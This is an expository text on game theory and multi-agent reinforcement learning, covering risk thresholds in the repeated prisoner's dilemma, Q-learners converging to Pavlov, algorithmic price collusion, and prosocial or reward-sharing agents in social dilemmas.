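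The strongest reason to prefer the risk threshold comes from experiments that vary S. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a critical value of w from axioms about which equilibrium players should select. This value is strictly higher than the usual equilibrium threshold, and it predicted behaviour well in their experiment. In one treatment, w was 3/4, greed in a single round equalled R − P, and fear was eight times as large. Trigger was an equilibrium because w was above the usual threshold of 1/2, but w was below the risk threshold of 0.9, and very few players cooperated.

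### A partner who is certain to play trigger

People may defect in these games because they distrust their partner or because they misjudge the trade-off between a gain now and losses later. To separate the two explanations, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against a computer and told them it used trigger. With T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the best plan is to cooperate in every round if w is above 1/2 and defect in every round if it is below.

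Among university students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at w = 0.1 to 76% at w = 0.7. The rise was much steeper than in experiments with human partners, which suggests that doubt about the partner holds cooperation back. But about a quarter of students still defected at w = 0.7, even though cooperating carried no risk.

Students made more mistakes in later rounds. About half cooperated at least once after they had already defected, although the computer would never cooperate with them again. Others cooperated for several rounds and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. Only 2% followed the best plan in every round of every game. So some of the defection between human partners is probably error, which p* can't account for.

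### More strategies and more equilibria

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, but Skyrms's table includes only two. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, sufficiently patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain in equilibrium any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than P.

*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a post on an online forum, argues that a repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt because it has both good and bad equilibria. But the repeated game has many good equilibria, and different ones favour different players. The post compares this to two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs.

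Suppose in the running example that Alice plans to defect in every third round, and to defect forever if Bob ever does. If Bob always cooperates, he averages 3.33 a round and she averages 5.33. At w = 0.9, Bob earns more by accepting this than by defecting, which would leave him with 3 in every later round. But if Bob has adopted trigger, he responds to Alice's first planned defection by defecting forever. They end up in mutual defection, even though both were willing to cooperate, because they had different terms in mind.

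Adding strategies also changes which outcomes learning reaches. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) studies replicator dynamics when players sometimes make mistakes. Trigger does badly in this setting because one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. The paper shows that trigger is not guaranteed a large basin of attraction when other strategies are present, but that a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift is, under certain conditions. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise, so two players who use it return to cooperation soon after a mistake.

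Part of the case for studying only two strategies is mathematical. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, earns the same totals as trigger in Skyrms's table, because it always cooperates with itself and loses only the first round to a player who always defects. Replacing trigger with tit for tat therefore leaves p* unchanged. Trigger is also the least risky cooperative strategy against always defect, so if it isn't risk dominant in that comparison, no other cooperative strategy is.

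People also use few of the available strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey covers 17 treatments in which researchers estimated players' strategies or asked for them directly. Always defect, trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most play in 15 of those treatments. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common, despite its success in evolutionary models.

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, accepts that people predictably cooperate above Blonski and colleagues' threshold but explains this with a different strategy, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and choose at random after any other result. The risk threshold could therefore predict cooperation well even if few people are choosing between trigger and always defect.

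Simple models of learning have also predicted cooperation well. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) assumed that experience and the game's parameters affect only the first move of each repeated game, and that later moves depend only on the previous round. Their model predicted cooperation in held-out data at least as well as machine learning algorithms and models with more parameters. Simulations in *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) suggest that evolutionary game theory can help predict when pairs of Q-learning programs will cooperate.

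Most of this evidence comes from games in which both players have the same payoffs, so cooperating in every round is an obvious and fair target. It therefore supports using the two-strategy stag hunt for symmetric games, but it is much less informative about cases like Alice and Bob's, where the players disagree about what cooperation should look like.

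## Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A learning program can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only if it responds to its partner's past moves and gives weight to future payoffs. Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, can do both. Economists study it partly because software that sets prices for shops might learn to cooperate to keep prices high.

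### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, known as a state, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future payoff from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best action in every later round. After each round, the agent adjusts the entry for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

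Here r is the payoff the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has moved to, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to a payoff one round later, relative to the same payoff now. It is used in the calculations exactly as w, the probability of another round, was for trigger. With γ = 0.6, earning 5 in every round is worth 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5, and earning 3 in every round is worth 7.5.

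In the running example, suppose both players have just defected and the agent's entry for defecting again is 10. They both defect again, so the agent receives 3 and returns to the same state. The new estimate is 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way toward 9, to 9.9.

The agent usually takes the action with the higher entry. With a small probability ε it explores by trying the other action, because otherwise it would never correct a low estimate of an action it doesn't take.

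### What one round of memory adds

An agent without memory has a single row in its table. If it remembers the last pair of moves, it has four rows and can follow any of 16 strategies. Four of these matter here:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Lose-shift | defect | cooperate | defect |
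| Trigger | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Pavlov | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

A player using Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats a move that earned T or R and changes one that earned P or S.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study which of these strategies two Q-learners reach. When both players use the same strategy, only always defect, trigger and Pavlov are fixed points. At a fixed point, the payoffs from acting on the table match its entries on average, so learning doesn't push the agents to change strategy. Tit for tat isn't a fixed point. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that the best reply to it is always cooperate if the agent is patient enough, and always defect if it isn't.

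Always defect is a fixed point for any γ, but Pavlov requires some patience. Suppose both players have been cooperating and the partner follows Pavlov. An agent that keeps cooperating earns R in this round and R in the next. If it defects once, it earns T now. The two moves then differ, so both players defect in the next round and earn P. Having made the same move again, they both go back to cooperating. The defection gains T − R now and loses R − P one round later, so it doesn't pay if

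γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

The other rows add no conditions. After mutual defection, the partner cooperates next, so the comparison is the same. After mismatched moves, the partner defects next, so the agent earns more immediately and restores cooperation sooner if it defects too.

In the running example, Pavlov requires γ above 1/2. Trigger requires only γ above 1/3, because its punishment lasts forever, while Pavlov's lasts one round. With the common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Pavlov would require γ above 1, which is impossible.

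Pavlov and always defect form a stag hunt when this condition holds, but a riskier one than trigger and always defect do. Against a partner who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and earns S each time. If these are the only two strategies and Pavlov starts by cooperating, the threshold is

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + γ(R − P) − (T − R))

In the running example, this is 3/(2 + 2γ). At γ = 0.6 it is 0.94, compared with 0.6 for trigger. It stays above 3/4 however patient the players are.

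### From always defect to Pavlov

Always defect and Pavlov can both be stable, so the starting values in the Q-table determine which one the agents learn. Bertrand and colleagues proved that agents that start out defecting in every state can still learn Pavlov. Their proof assumes self-play, in which both players use the same Q-table.

The starting values must also be optimistic about cooperating. After mutual defection and after mutual cooperation, the entry for cooperating has to be higher than what the agents would earn in the long run if they kept defecting in that state. In the running example with γ = 0.6, the conditions are:

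- The entry for cooperating after mutual defection is between 7.5 and 9.375.
- The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is between 9.375 and 12.5, and is higher than the entry for defecting after mutual defection.

Permanent defection has a value of 7.5, and permanent cooperation has a value of 12.5. An agent expects a value of 9.375 when it defects after mutual cooperation and then alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

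The next table follows one set of starting values that meets these conditions, with α = 0.1 and no exploration. The agents begin after a round of mutual defection.

| Entry | Start | After 40 rounds | After 46 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect after mutual defection | 10 | 7.99 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| Cooperate after mutual defection | 8 | 8 | 9.07 | 9.33 |
| Defect after mutual cooperation | 12 | 12 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
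| Cooperate after mutual cooperation | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12.5 |
| **Strategy** | Always defect | Lose-shift | Pavlov | Pavlov |

At first both players defect in every round, and each player's Q-value for defecting falls towards 7.5. After 40 rounds it drops below the Q-value for cooperating, which is still at its initial value of 8, so both players try cooperating. If the Q-value for cooperating had started below 7.5, they would have kept defecting forever.

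The agents are now playing lose-shift. They cooperate after mutual defection, but defect after mutual cooperation because the entry for defecting there is still 12. Alternating between the two earns too little to sustain a value of 12, so that entry falls towards 9.375. After six rounds it drops below 11, the entry for continuing to cooperate, and the agents reach Pavlov and cooperate in every round from then on. The entry for continuing to cooperate rises towards 12.5, so they have no reason to switch again. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, agents failed to reach Pavlov when the starting values broke any one of the conditions.

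The temptation T has no effect on this path. Two players who share a table, start in the same state and never explore always make the same move, so neither ever earns T or S. The agents would take the same 46 rounds if T were 60, although Pavlov would then be far from an equilibrium. They also never visit the states in which only one player cooperated. Pavlov's threat is to defect in those states, and the agents have that rule only because of their starting values.

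Exploration makes T and S matter again, and Pavlov remains a fixed point only if exploration is rare enough. In the running example with γ = 0.6, the agents must explore in less than about 2% of rounds. Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem shows that if the exploration and learning rates are both small enough, the agents very probably reach either Pavlov or lose-shift, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/α. This result is weaker than the one without exploration because agents who play lose-shift cooperate only every other round, with an average payoff of 4 in the running example.

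The experiments used payoffs that favour cooperation more (T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8), so Pavlov requires only γ > 1/8. Bertrand and colleagues set γ at 0.6 and ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates. More trials led to cooperation when these rates were lower, and none did when agents explored 20% of the time.

They also tested deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, so researchers can't set the starting values directly. The network first played a few hundred iterations against a random opponent, which taught it to defect in every state. It then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. In the five runs they show, the agents began by always defecting and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

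The theorems don't explain this result because they require the value of cooperating to start out higher after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection. Against a random opponent, cooperating has the same long-run value in every state. Because of this difference, tabular agents in the running example with γ = 0.6 would get stuck in lose-shift if they started from the values learned against a random opponent and never explored.

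### Cooperation without memory

Q-learners sometimes cooperate even when they have no memory and so can't punish defection. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a game in which two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs come from this game with g = 1.8. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents learned to defect when g was low, but when it was high they cooperated much of the time, with occasional bouts of defection.

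Errors in the agents' estimates cause these cycles. While both are cooperating, an agent that explores by defecting earns T, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the agent defects regularly, and its partner soon does the same. Both now earn P, and because they defect in almost every round, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating stay close to its value when both agents cooperated. Both therefore return to cooperating at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

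They analysed a simplified version in which learning is continuous and both agents start with the same estimates. Partial cooperation can persist there if the probability of choosing at random is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This limit is 67% at g = 1.8 and 18% at g = 1.2. Even below it, some starting estimates lead to defection.

Cooperation of this kind differs from Pavlov because, if one agent's behaviour were fixed, the other would earn more by defecting in every round. Defecting against Pavlov lowers an agent's payoff in the next round. Geng and colleagues, who derive the same limit for the donation game, attribute memoryless cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates.

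Small design changes can remove this collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza show that it disappears in algorithms that update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found hardly any collusion among memoryless price-setting agents that didn't update at the same time, as the coupling explanation would predict. The collusion may also be temporary. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes it in its subtitle as "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", and *Learned Collusion* (2023) notes that memoryless estimates can't support collusion once experimentation dies out.

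### Patience, learning rates and separate tables

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how outcomes vary with the learning rate and the discount factor. In the study it reviews, R − P was 1, greed and fear were both 0.2, and agents explored 1% of the time. Cooperation was high when agents had a low learning rate, which preserved most of their past experience, and a high discount factor, which gave the future a lot of weight. Cooperation was moderate when both were low. When the learning rate was high enough that agents largely overwrote their past experience, defection took over.

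The high-cooperation region is consistent with Pavlov, the strategy the reviewers say the agents adopted. With these payoffs, Pavlov requires γ above 0.2, so it can't explain cooperation among the most short-sighted agents. Their cooperation may be closer to the memoryless kind.

Real competitors wouldn't normally share a Q-table, so it matters whether Pavlov is still stable when each agent has its own. Geng and colleagues proved that it is in the donation game, under the same condition on γ, and their simulated agents learned it reliably. Trigger, however, became unstable when agents were very patient and rarely explored. According to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), Barfuss and Meylahn found in 2023 that random variation in separate learners' experience roughly doubled how often they ended up cooperating.

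Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, dropped the special starting values as well. They gave each agent its own table, used ten different sets of starting values and never let exploration stop. Their agents kept moving between strategies, so the researchers measured how much time they spent on each over 200 million rounds. They used only settings where the starting values no longer affected the result.

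Meylahn and Schäfer predicted that Pavlov would outlast always defect when the smallest gap between the two entries in any row is larger under Pavlov, since a larger gap is harder for random errors to reverse. When exploration is very rare, this requires

γ > ((T − R) + (P − S))/(R − P)

This is the same as the condition for Pavlov to be risk dominant over always defect, which follows from setting p* below 1/2 in the formula above. More exploration makes the requirement stricter.

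The prediction worked well in the 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings they simulated, with exploration rates of 10% to 20%. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5, it scored about 0.95 at identifying when agents would spend most of their time in mutual defection. It was less accurate at predicting mutual cooperation, partly because agents often spent time in states where only one of them cooperated.

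With Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs, the condition is γ > 1/4, which their value of 0.6 easily meets. With the running example's payoffs, it is γ > 2, which no agent can meet. Q-learners in the running example can therefore reach Pavlov if they share a table and start with the right values, but separate learners who keep exploring should spend most of their time defecting, however patient they are.

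### Software that sets prices

In the best-known pricing simulations, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners compete as sellers. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, as happens under Pavlov, and then both returned to the high price.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) repeated the simulation with different discount factors and measured profits on an index from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The average index rose from 0.20 at γ = 0.1 to 0.65 at γ = 0.95. More patient agents should find it easier to sustain high prices through threats. But punishment in the next round has little weight at γ = 0.1, so threats probably don't account for all of the profit above the competitive level.

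The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that stations' profit margins rose only when several local competitors had adopted the software. This suggests that the programs weakened competition between stations, because if they had only helped each station judge demand better, a station should have gained from adopting the software alone.

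The study is much weaker evidence that the stations' software learned as the simulated agents did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that margins rose over a couple of years, while Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about a million rounds. The stations changed prices about once an hour, so a million price changes would take more than a century. The software must have learned faster, trained on something other than live sales, or raised prices in some other way. Margins also can't show whether the programs had learned to retaliate or were making correlated errors. To tell which, researchers would need to see how the software responds when a competitor cuts its price.

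## Agents that value or share each other's rewards

A designer who has no control over a game's payoffs can still change what an agent learns to maximise. One way is to give the agent a stake in its partner's reward as well as its own, so that its utility is

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

The weight α is 0 for a selfish agent, 1/2 for one that values both rewards equally, and 1 for one that values only its partner's. Researchers call agents with a positive weight prosocial.

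The weight doesn't affect the value of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, since both players then get the same reward. It matters when only one player cooperates. An agent that exploits a cooperator gains T − R, but its partner loses R − S. Greed is therefore

(1 − α)(T − R) − α(R − S) = (T − R) − α(T − S)

An agent that defects against a defector saves P − S, but its partner misses out on T − P. Fear is therefore

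(1 − α)(P − S) − α(T − P) = (P − S) − α(T − S)

Greed and fear both fall by α(T − S), as they would with a fixed bonus of that size for cooperating. In the running example, T − S is 6, so greed is 1 − 6α and fear is 3 − 6α. The game is a stag hunt for any α between 1/6 and 1/2, with a threshold of p* = (3 − 6α)/2.

| Weight α | Greed | Fear | Game | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | none; defection is dominant |
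| 1/6 | 0 | 2 | On the border | 1 |
| 1/4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Stag hunt | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | −1 | 1 | Stag hunt | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | −2 | 0 | On the border | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 | Harmony | none; cooperation is dominant |

A small weight on its partner's reward is enough to remove an agent's greed, because exploiting a cooperator gains the agent 1 while its partner loses 5. Removing fear takes a much larger weight, since an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 3 and its partner gains only 3.

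As with the bonus, this path to a stag hunt exists only because fear is larger than greed. With the common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so raising the weight turns the game into chicken at 1/5 and into harmony at 2/5.

### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied what happens when the game is a stag hunt from the start and a designer may control only one of the learners. They proved that the basin of attraction of mutual stag hunting grows with either player's weight. In a game with R > T ≥ P > S, an agent with weight α has the threshold

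p* = [(P − S) − α(T − S)] / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

The denominator doesn't contain α, so the threshold falls in a straight line as the weight rises. It reaches zero at

α* = (P − S)/(T − S)

Above this weight, hunting stag is dominant for the agent. Its partner then learns to hunt stag too, even if the partner is selfish, because R is larger than T. A single agent with a high enough weight therefore leaves mutual stag hunting as the only stable outcome. (A footnote in the paper states the condition for risk dominance the wrong way round.)

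In the T = 4 game the threshold is 3/4 − α. An agent that values both rewards equally still needs to believe there is at least a 25% chance that its partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag becomes dominant only when α, the weight on the partner's reward, exceeds 3/4, which means the agent values its partner's reward more than three times as much as its own. The weight must be this high because a lone stag hunter gives up 3 and raises its partner's reward by only 1.

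Peysakhovich and Lerer tested only weights of 0 and 1/2, because an agent with a weight above 1/2 may accept outcomes that are bad for itself and lower the total reward. The theorem therefore predicts that prosocial agents will cooperate more often in these experiments but doesn't guarantee cooperation.

The first experiment was a matrix game with R = 2 and T = P = 1, in which the payoff S for hunting alone varied. A weight of 1/2 halves the threshold in this game. If S were −4, for example, it would fall from 0.83 to 0.42. Pairs of policy gradient learners reached mutual stag hunting more often when at least one was prosocial, and one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

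The benefit was less reliable in groups of five. In one set of games, each agent chose a single action to play against all its neighbours in a network. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt stag if that agent was at the centre and the others were connected only to it, but it had little effect if every agent was connected to every other.

Prosociality did worst in the weakest-link game. Each of five players chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high, they coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium, in which everyone makes the maximum effort.

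The payoffs may explain this. A selfish player gains from one more unit of effort only if the probability that all the others will match it is above 1/A. For a prosocial player, who in this experiment gave equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, the threshold is 0.6/A. But if the other four players choose their efforts at random, the probability that they all choose the top level, 5, is only 1 in 1,296. Prosociality does little to make the top level worth trying, because extra effort helps nobody unless everyone else matches it.

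Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games in which agents had to learn how to cooperate from images of the board or screen:

| Game | Cooperative policy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Reach the stag together for 5 points each, instead of collecting plants worth 1 | An agent that reaches the stag alone loses points |
| Harvest | Wait for plants to mature, when picking one gives both agents 2 points | The other agent picks the plant early for 1 point |
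| Escalation | Keep stepping onto marked squares together for 1 point each per step | If one agent stops, the other loses points in proportion to the length of the streak |
| Escalation Pong, based on the Atari game | Keep the ball in play for 1 point each per hit | If one agent misses, the other loses points in proportion to the number of hits |

The first three games took place on a five-by-five grid. Agents trained for 200,000 episodes in the first two games, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Pong. Higher risk led to less cooperation. Prosocial agents generally cooperated more, although the effect was weak in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest.

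One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, an agent that waits makes it easy for its partner to learn the benefit of waiting. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent, so agents often meet it alone early in training and learn to stay away. A prosocial agent also learns to avoid the stag before it has had much chance to learn that a joint hunt would benefit its partner. When both agents were prosocial, each had a reason to join the hunt to spare the other the penalty for meeting the stag alone.

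### When only one agent is prosocial

In a stag hunt, a prosocial agent can lead a selfish one to cooperate. In the T = 4 game with a weight of 1/2 for the first player and 0 for the second, the simple policy gradient update changes the first player's cooperation rate in proportion to 4θ₂ − 1 and the second player's in proportion to 4θ₁ − 3. Two selfish players who both start at 0.6 learn to defect. When the first player is prosocial and the step size is 0.1, the first player's rate rises from 0.6 to 0.74 and then 0.86, while the second player's falls to 0.54. The first player's rate is then above the selfish player's threshold of 0.75, so the second player's rate starts to rise, and both reach 1 after eight steps.

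The same approach fails in the running example. With a weight of 1/3, the prosocial player's rate changes in proportion to 2θ₂ − 1. The selfish player's rate changes in proportion to 2θ₁ − 3, which is negative whatever the prosocial player does. Starting from 0.6, the selfish player stops cooperating after four steps. The prosocial player's rate rises briefly to 0.62 and then falls to zero, because they are now in a stag hunt with a partner who always hunts hare.

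Raising the weight above 1/2 leaves the prosocial player worse off, because it then cooperates whatever the partner does. The selfish player defects and earns 6 a round, while the prosocial player earns 0.

The next table gives average rewards after learning, excluding gains and losses during learning. The averages assume that the agents use the simple policy gradient update and that every pair of starting rates is equally likely.

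| Game and weight | Neither prosocial | One prosocial: that agent, its partner | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4 stag hunt, α = 1/2 | 3.25 each | 4, 4 | 4.75 each |
| Running example, α = 1/3 | 3 each | 3, 3 | 4 each |
| Running example, α = 0.6 | 3 each | 0, 6 | 5 each |

In the stag hunt, a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward should make that agent prosocial. Doing so raises the agent's average reward by 0.75 whether or not the other agent is prosocial, because cooperation's basin of attraction grows from one-eighth of the starting points with no prosocial agents to half with one and seven-eighths with two.

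With a weight of 0.6 in the running example, the designers face the original prisoner's dilemma again. Each does better by leaving their own agent selfish, but both do better if both agents have this weight than if both are selfish. A weight of 1/3 avoids this problem because the agent stops cooperating with a partner who defects. Its designer gains if the other designer also chooses 1/3, and otherwise loses only the reward the agent gives up while learning.

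This protection depends on some fear remaining. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight of 0.3 removes fear but not greed, so a prosocial agent keeps cooperating with a selfish partner and earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial agents can be exploited in social dilemmas. They also note that even in a stag hunt, an agent should play selfishly if its partner can't learn to cooperate.

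Evolutionary models show a similar contrast. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), individuals differ in how altruistic they are, and those with higher payoffs spread. In a stag hunt, the population evolves into altruists who always cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each individual the highest payoff. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) studies populations in which some members cooperate regardless of payoffs. In a stag hunt, the others cooperate too once the number of committed cooperators passes a tipping point. In a prisoner's dilemma, the others exploit the committed cooperators by defecting, however many there are.

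### Contracts to share rewards

A prosocial weight changes only how an agent values rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed that players instead sign a binding contract to hand over part of what they earn. Each player keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, each receives s times their own original reward plus 1 − s times the other's, which is the same formula as before with α = 1 − s.

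A prosocial weight changes an agent's own incentives by making it value its partner's reward. Giving away part of a reward instead changes the partner's incentives, because the partner then gains when the giver does. A selfish player can therefore profit from giving away some of its reward. As with promised payments, a player's own incentives depend on how much the other has agreed to give.

Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation is dominant. A related measure, Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer's selfishness level, requires only that the best outcome for the group be an equilibrium. The table shows the share that players can keep under each standard. The last three games are Willis and colleagues' examples.

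| Game | Largest share kept if cooperation must be dominant | Largest share kept if mutual cooperation need only be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Chicken: T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stag hunt: R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

At the limits in the table, players may be indifferent between the two actions. In the running example, if players keep half of their own rewards, a player facing a defector gets 3 whether it cooperates or defects.

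The two standards agree in the second and third games, where removing greed leaves no fear. In the running example, sharing removes greed first and leaves a stag hunt. Its threshold is 1 if players keep 5/6 of their rewards, and 1/2 if they keep 2/3. Willis and colleagues chose the stricter standard because players may fail to reach a good equilibrium if they doubt each other or have several equilibria to choose from.

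The stricter standard also has limits. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if cooperating always raises the group's total reward. The running example just misses this condition, because the total is 6 whether one player cooperates or neither does. In the T = 4 game, a lone cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 4. Cooperation is not dominant in that game even if the players share all rewards equally, although sharing lowers the threshold from 3/4 to 1/4.

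Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a clear reason to sign a contract that makes cooperation dominant, because in the running example each gets 5 with it and 3 without it. In chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway would refuse to sign, because exploiting that cooperation yields 4 and the contract would lead to 3. A stag hunter with the same expectation neither gains nor loses by signing, because it gets R either way.

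Larger groups may need to share much more. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, defecting earns a player 1, while cooperating gives the other players 3, divided equally among them. The largest share of their own rewards that n players can each keep without gaining from defection is 3/(n + 2), which is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/4 for ten. If cooperating instead gives all 3 to one neighbour, players can keep 3/4 in a group of any size, provided that each gives the rest to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits them. If they must divide the rest among everyone, the limit is the same as in the first game.

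### Sharing among learning agents

In richer environments, researchers can't read the self-interest level from a payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training seven agents to be selfish and then gradually increasing how much of their rewards they shared. The researchers looked for the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep without significantly reducing the group's total reward. Each agent learned separately with PPO, and the researchers repeated the training five times.

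In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as agents pick them, and a patch dies if they take every apple. Selfish agents stripped the patches. The group's average total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%, so the self-interest level was between 29% and 33%. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, and the level was between 25% and 29%. One agent there cleaned full-time, and its only reward was its share of the others' apples.

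These figures are less extreme than they seem because each agent splits what it gives away among six others. An agent that keeps 29% of its reward still values an apple it picks itself about two and a half times as much as one picked by any other agent.

Agents that started with the skills to harvest or clean, but had never met other agents, could sometimes cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards than the estimated level, though they learned more slowly. Willis and colleagues caution that agents that have already learned to be selfish might stay selfish at those levels. This would fit a stag hunt, but they didn't test whether the games had that structure.

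In tests without the gradual training, groups did best at the estimated self-interest level and worse with a single reward shared by the whole team. When every agent receives the same reward, each has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and some may become idle.

Sharing rewards during training also doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative elsewhere. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine copies that all received the same reward for the team's result. The teams improved at their tasks, but the model's share of stag choices in a stag hunt test fell from 98% to 56% during training. They found that cooperation in their wider set of tests varied with each game's incentives and enforcement.

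### Guilt and fairness

Guilt is another way to model concern for others, besides putting a weight on the partner's reward. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built agents that lose utility when a partner gets less than they believe the partner expected. The loss is the shortfall multiplied by a guilt sensitivity, θ.

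Suppose that in the running example an agent believes its partner expects 3, the payoff from mutual defection. If the agent exploits a cooperating partner, the partner gets 3 less than it expected, so guilt lowers T from 6 to 6 − 3θ. The other payoffs don't change, because the partner gets at least 3 in every other outcome. With θ = 2/3, the game becomes the T = 4 stag hunt. More guilt would lower T further but leave fear at 3, because a partner who expects mutual defection isn't disappointed by it.

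Higher expectations can also remove fear. In the T = 4 game, when the agent believes its partner expects a payoff of at least 4 and the partner hunts hare, the agent leaves it 1 further below that expectation by hunting hare than by hunting stag. Hunting stag is then dominant for θ above 3. Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Guilt therefore strengthens cooperation where agents already expect it of each other, but it can't create those expectations. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, guilt-averse agents cooperated from more starting points if they also updated their beliefs about what their partners expected.

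Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced the sum of rewards with a measure that favours equal outcomes. An agent's utility is the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of its partner's, with α between 0 and 1. Doubling a small payoff counts as much as doubling a large one, so a very unequal split scores badly. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma if α is at least

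(log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

The formula requires positive payoffs, so 1 is added to each payoff in the running example, giving T = 7, R = 6, P = 4 and S = 1. The minimum weight is then about 0.09, but cooperation is never dominant. Even at α = 1, an agent facing a defector prefers to defect, because it values two payoffs of 4 above a split of 7 and 1. An agent that valued the plain sum would be indifferent, since both outcomes total 8. The fairness objective therefore produces a stag hunt at every weight from about 0.09 to 1, and the threshold is still about 0.34 when α = 1.

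Adding 10 to each payoff instead of 1 raises the minimum weight to 0.16, although selfish players' incentives are the same in both games. These altruism thresholds are therefore hard to compare between games.

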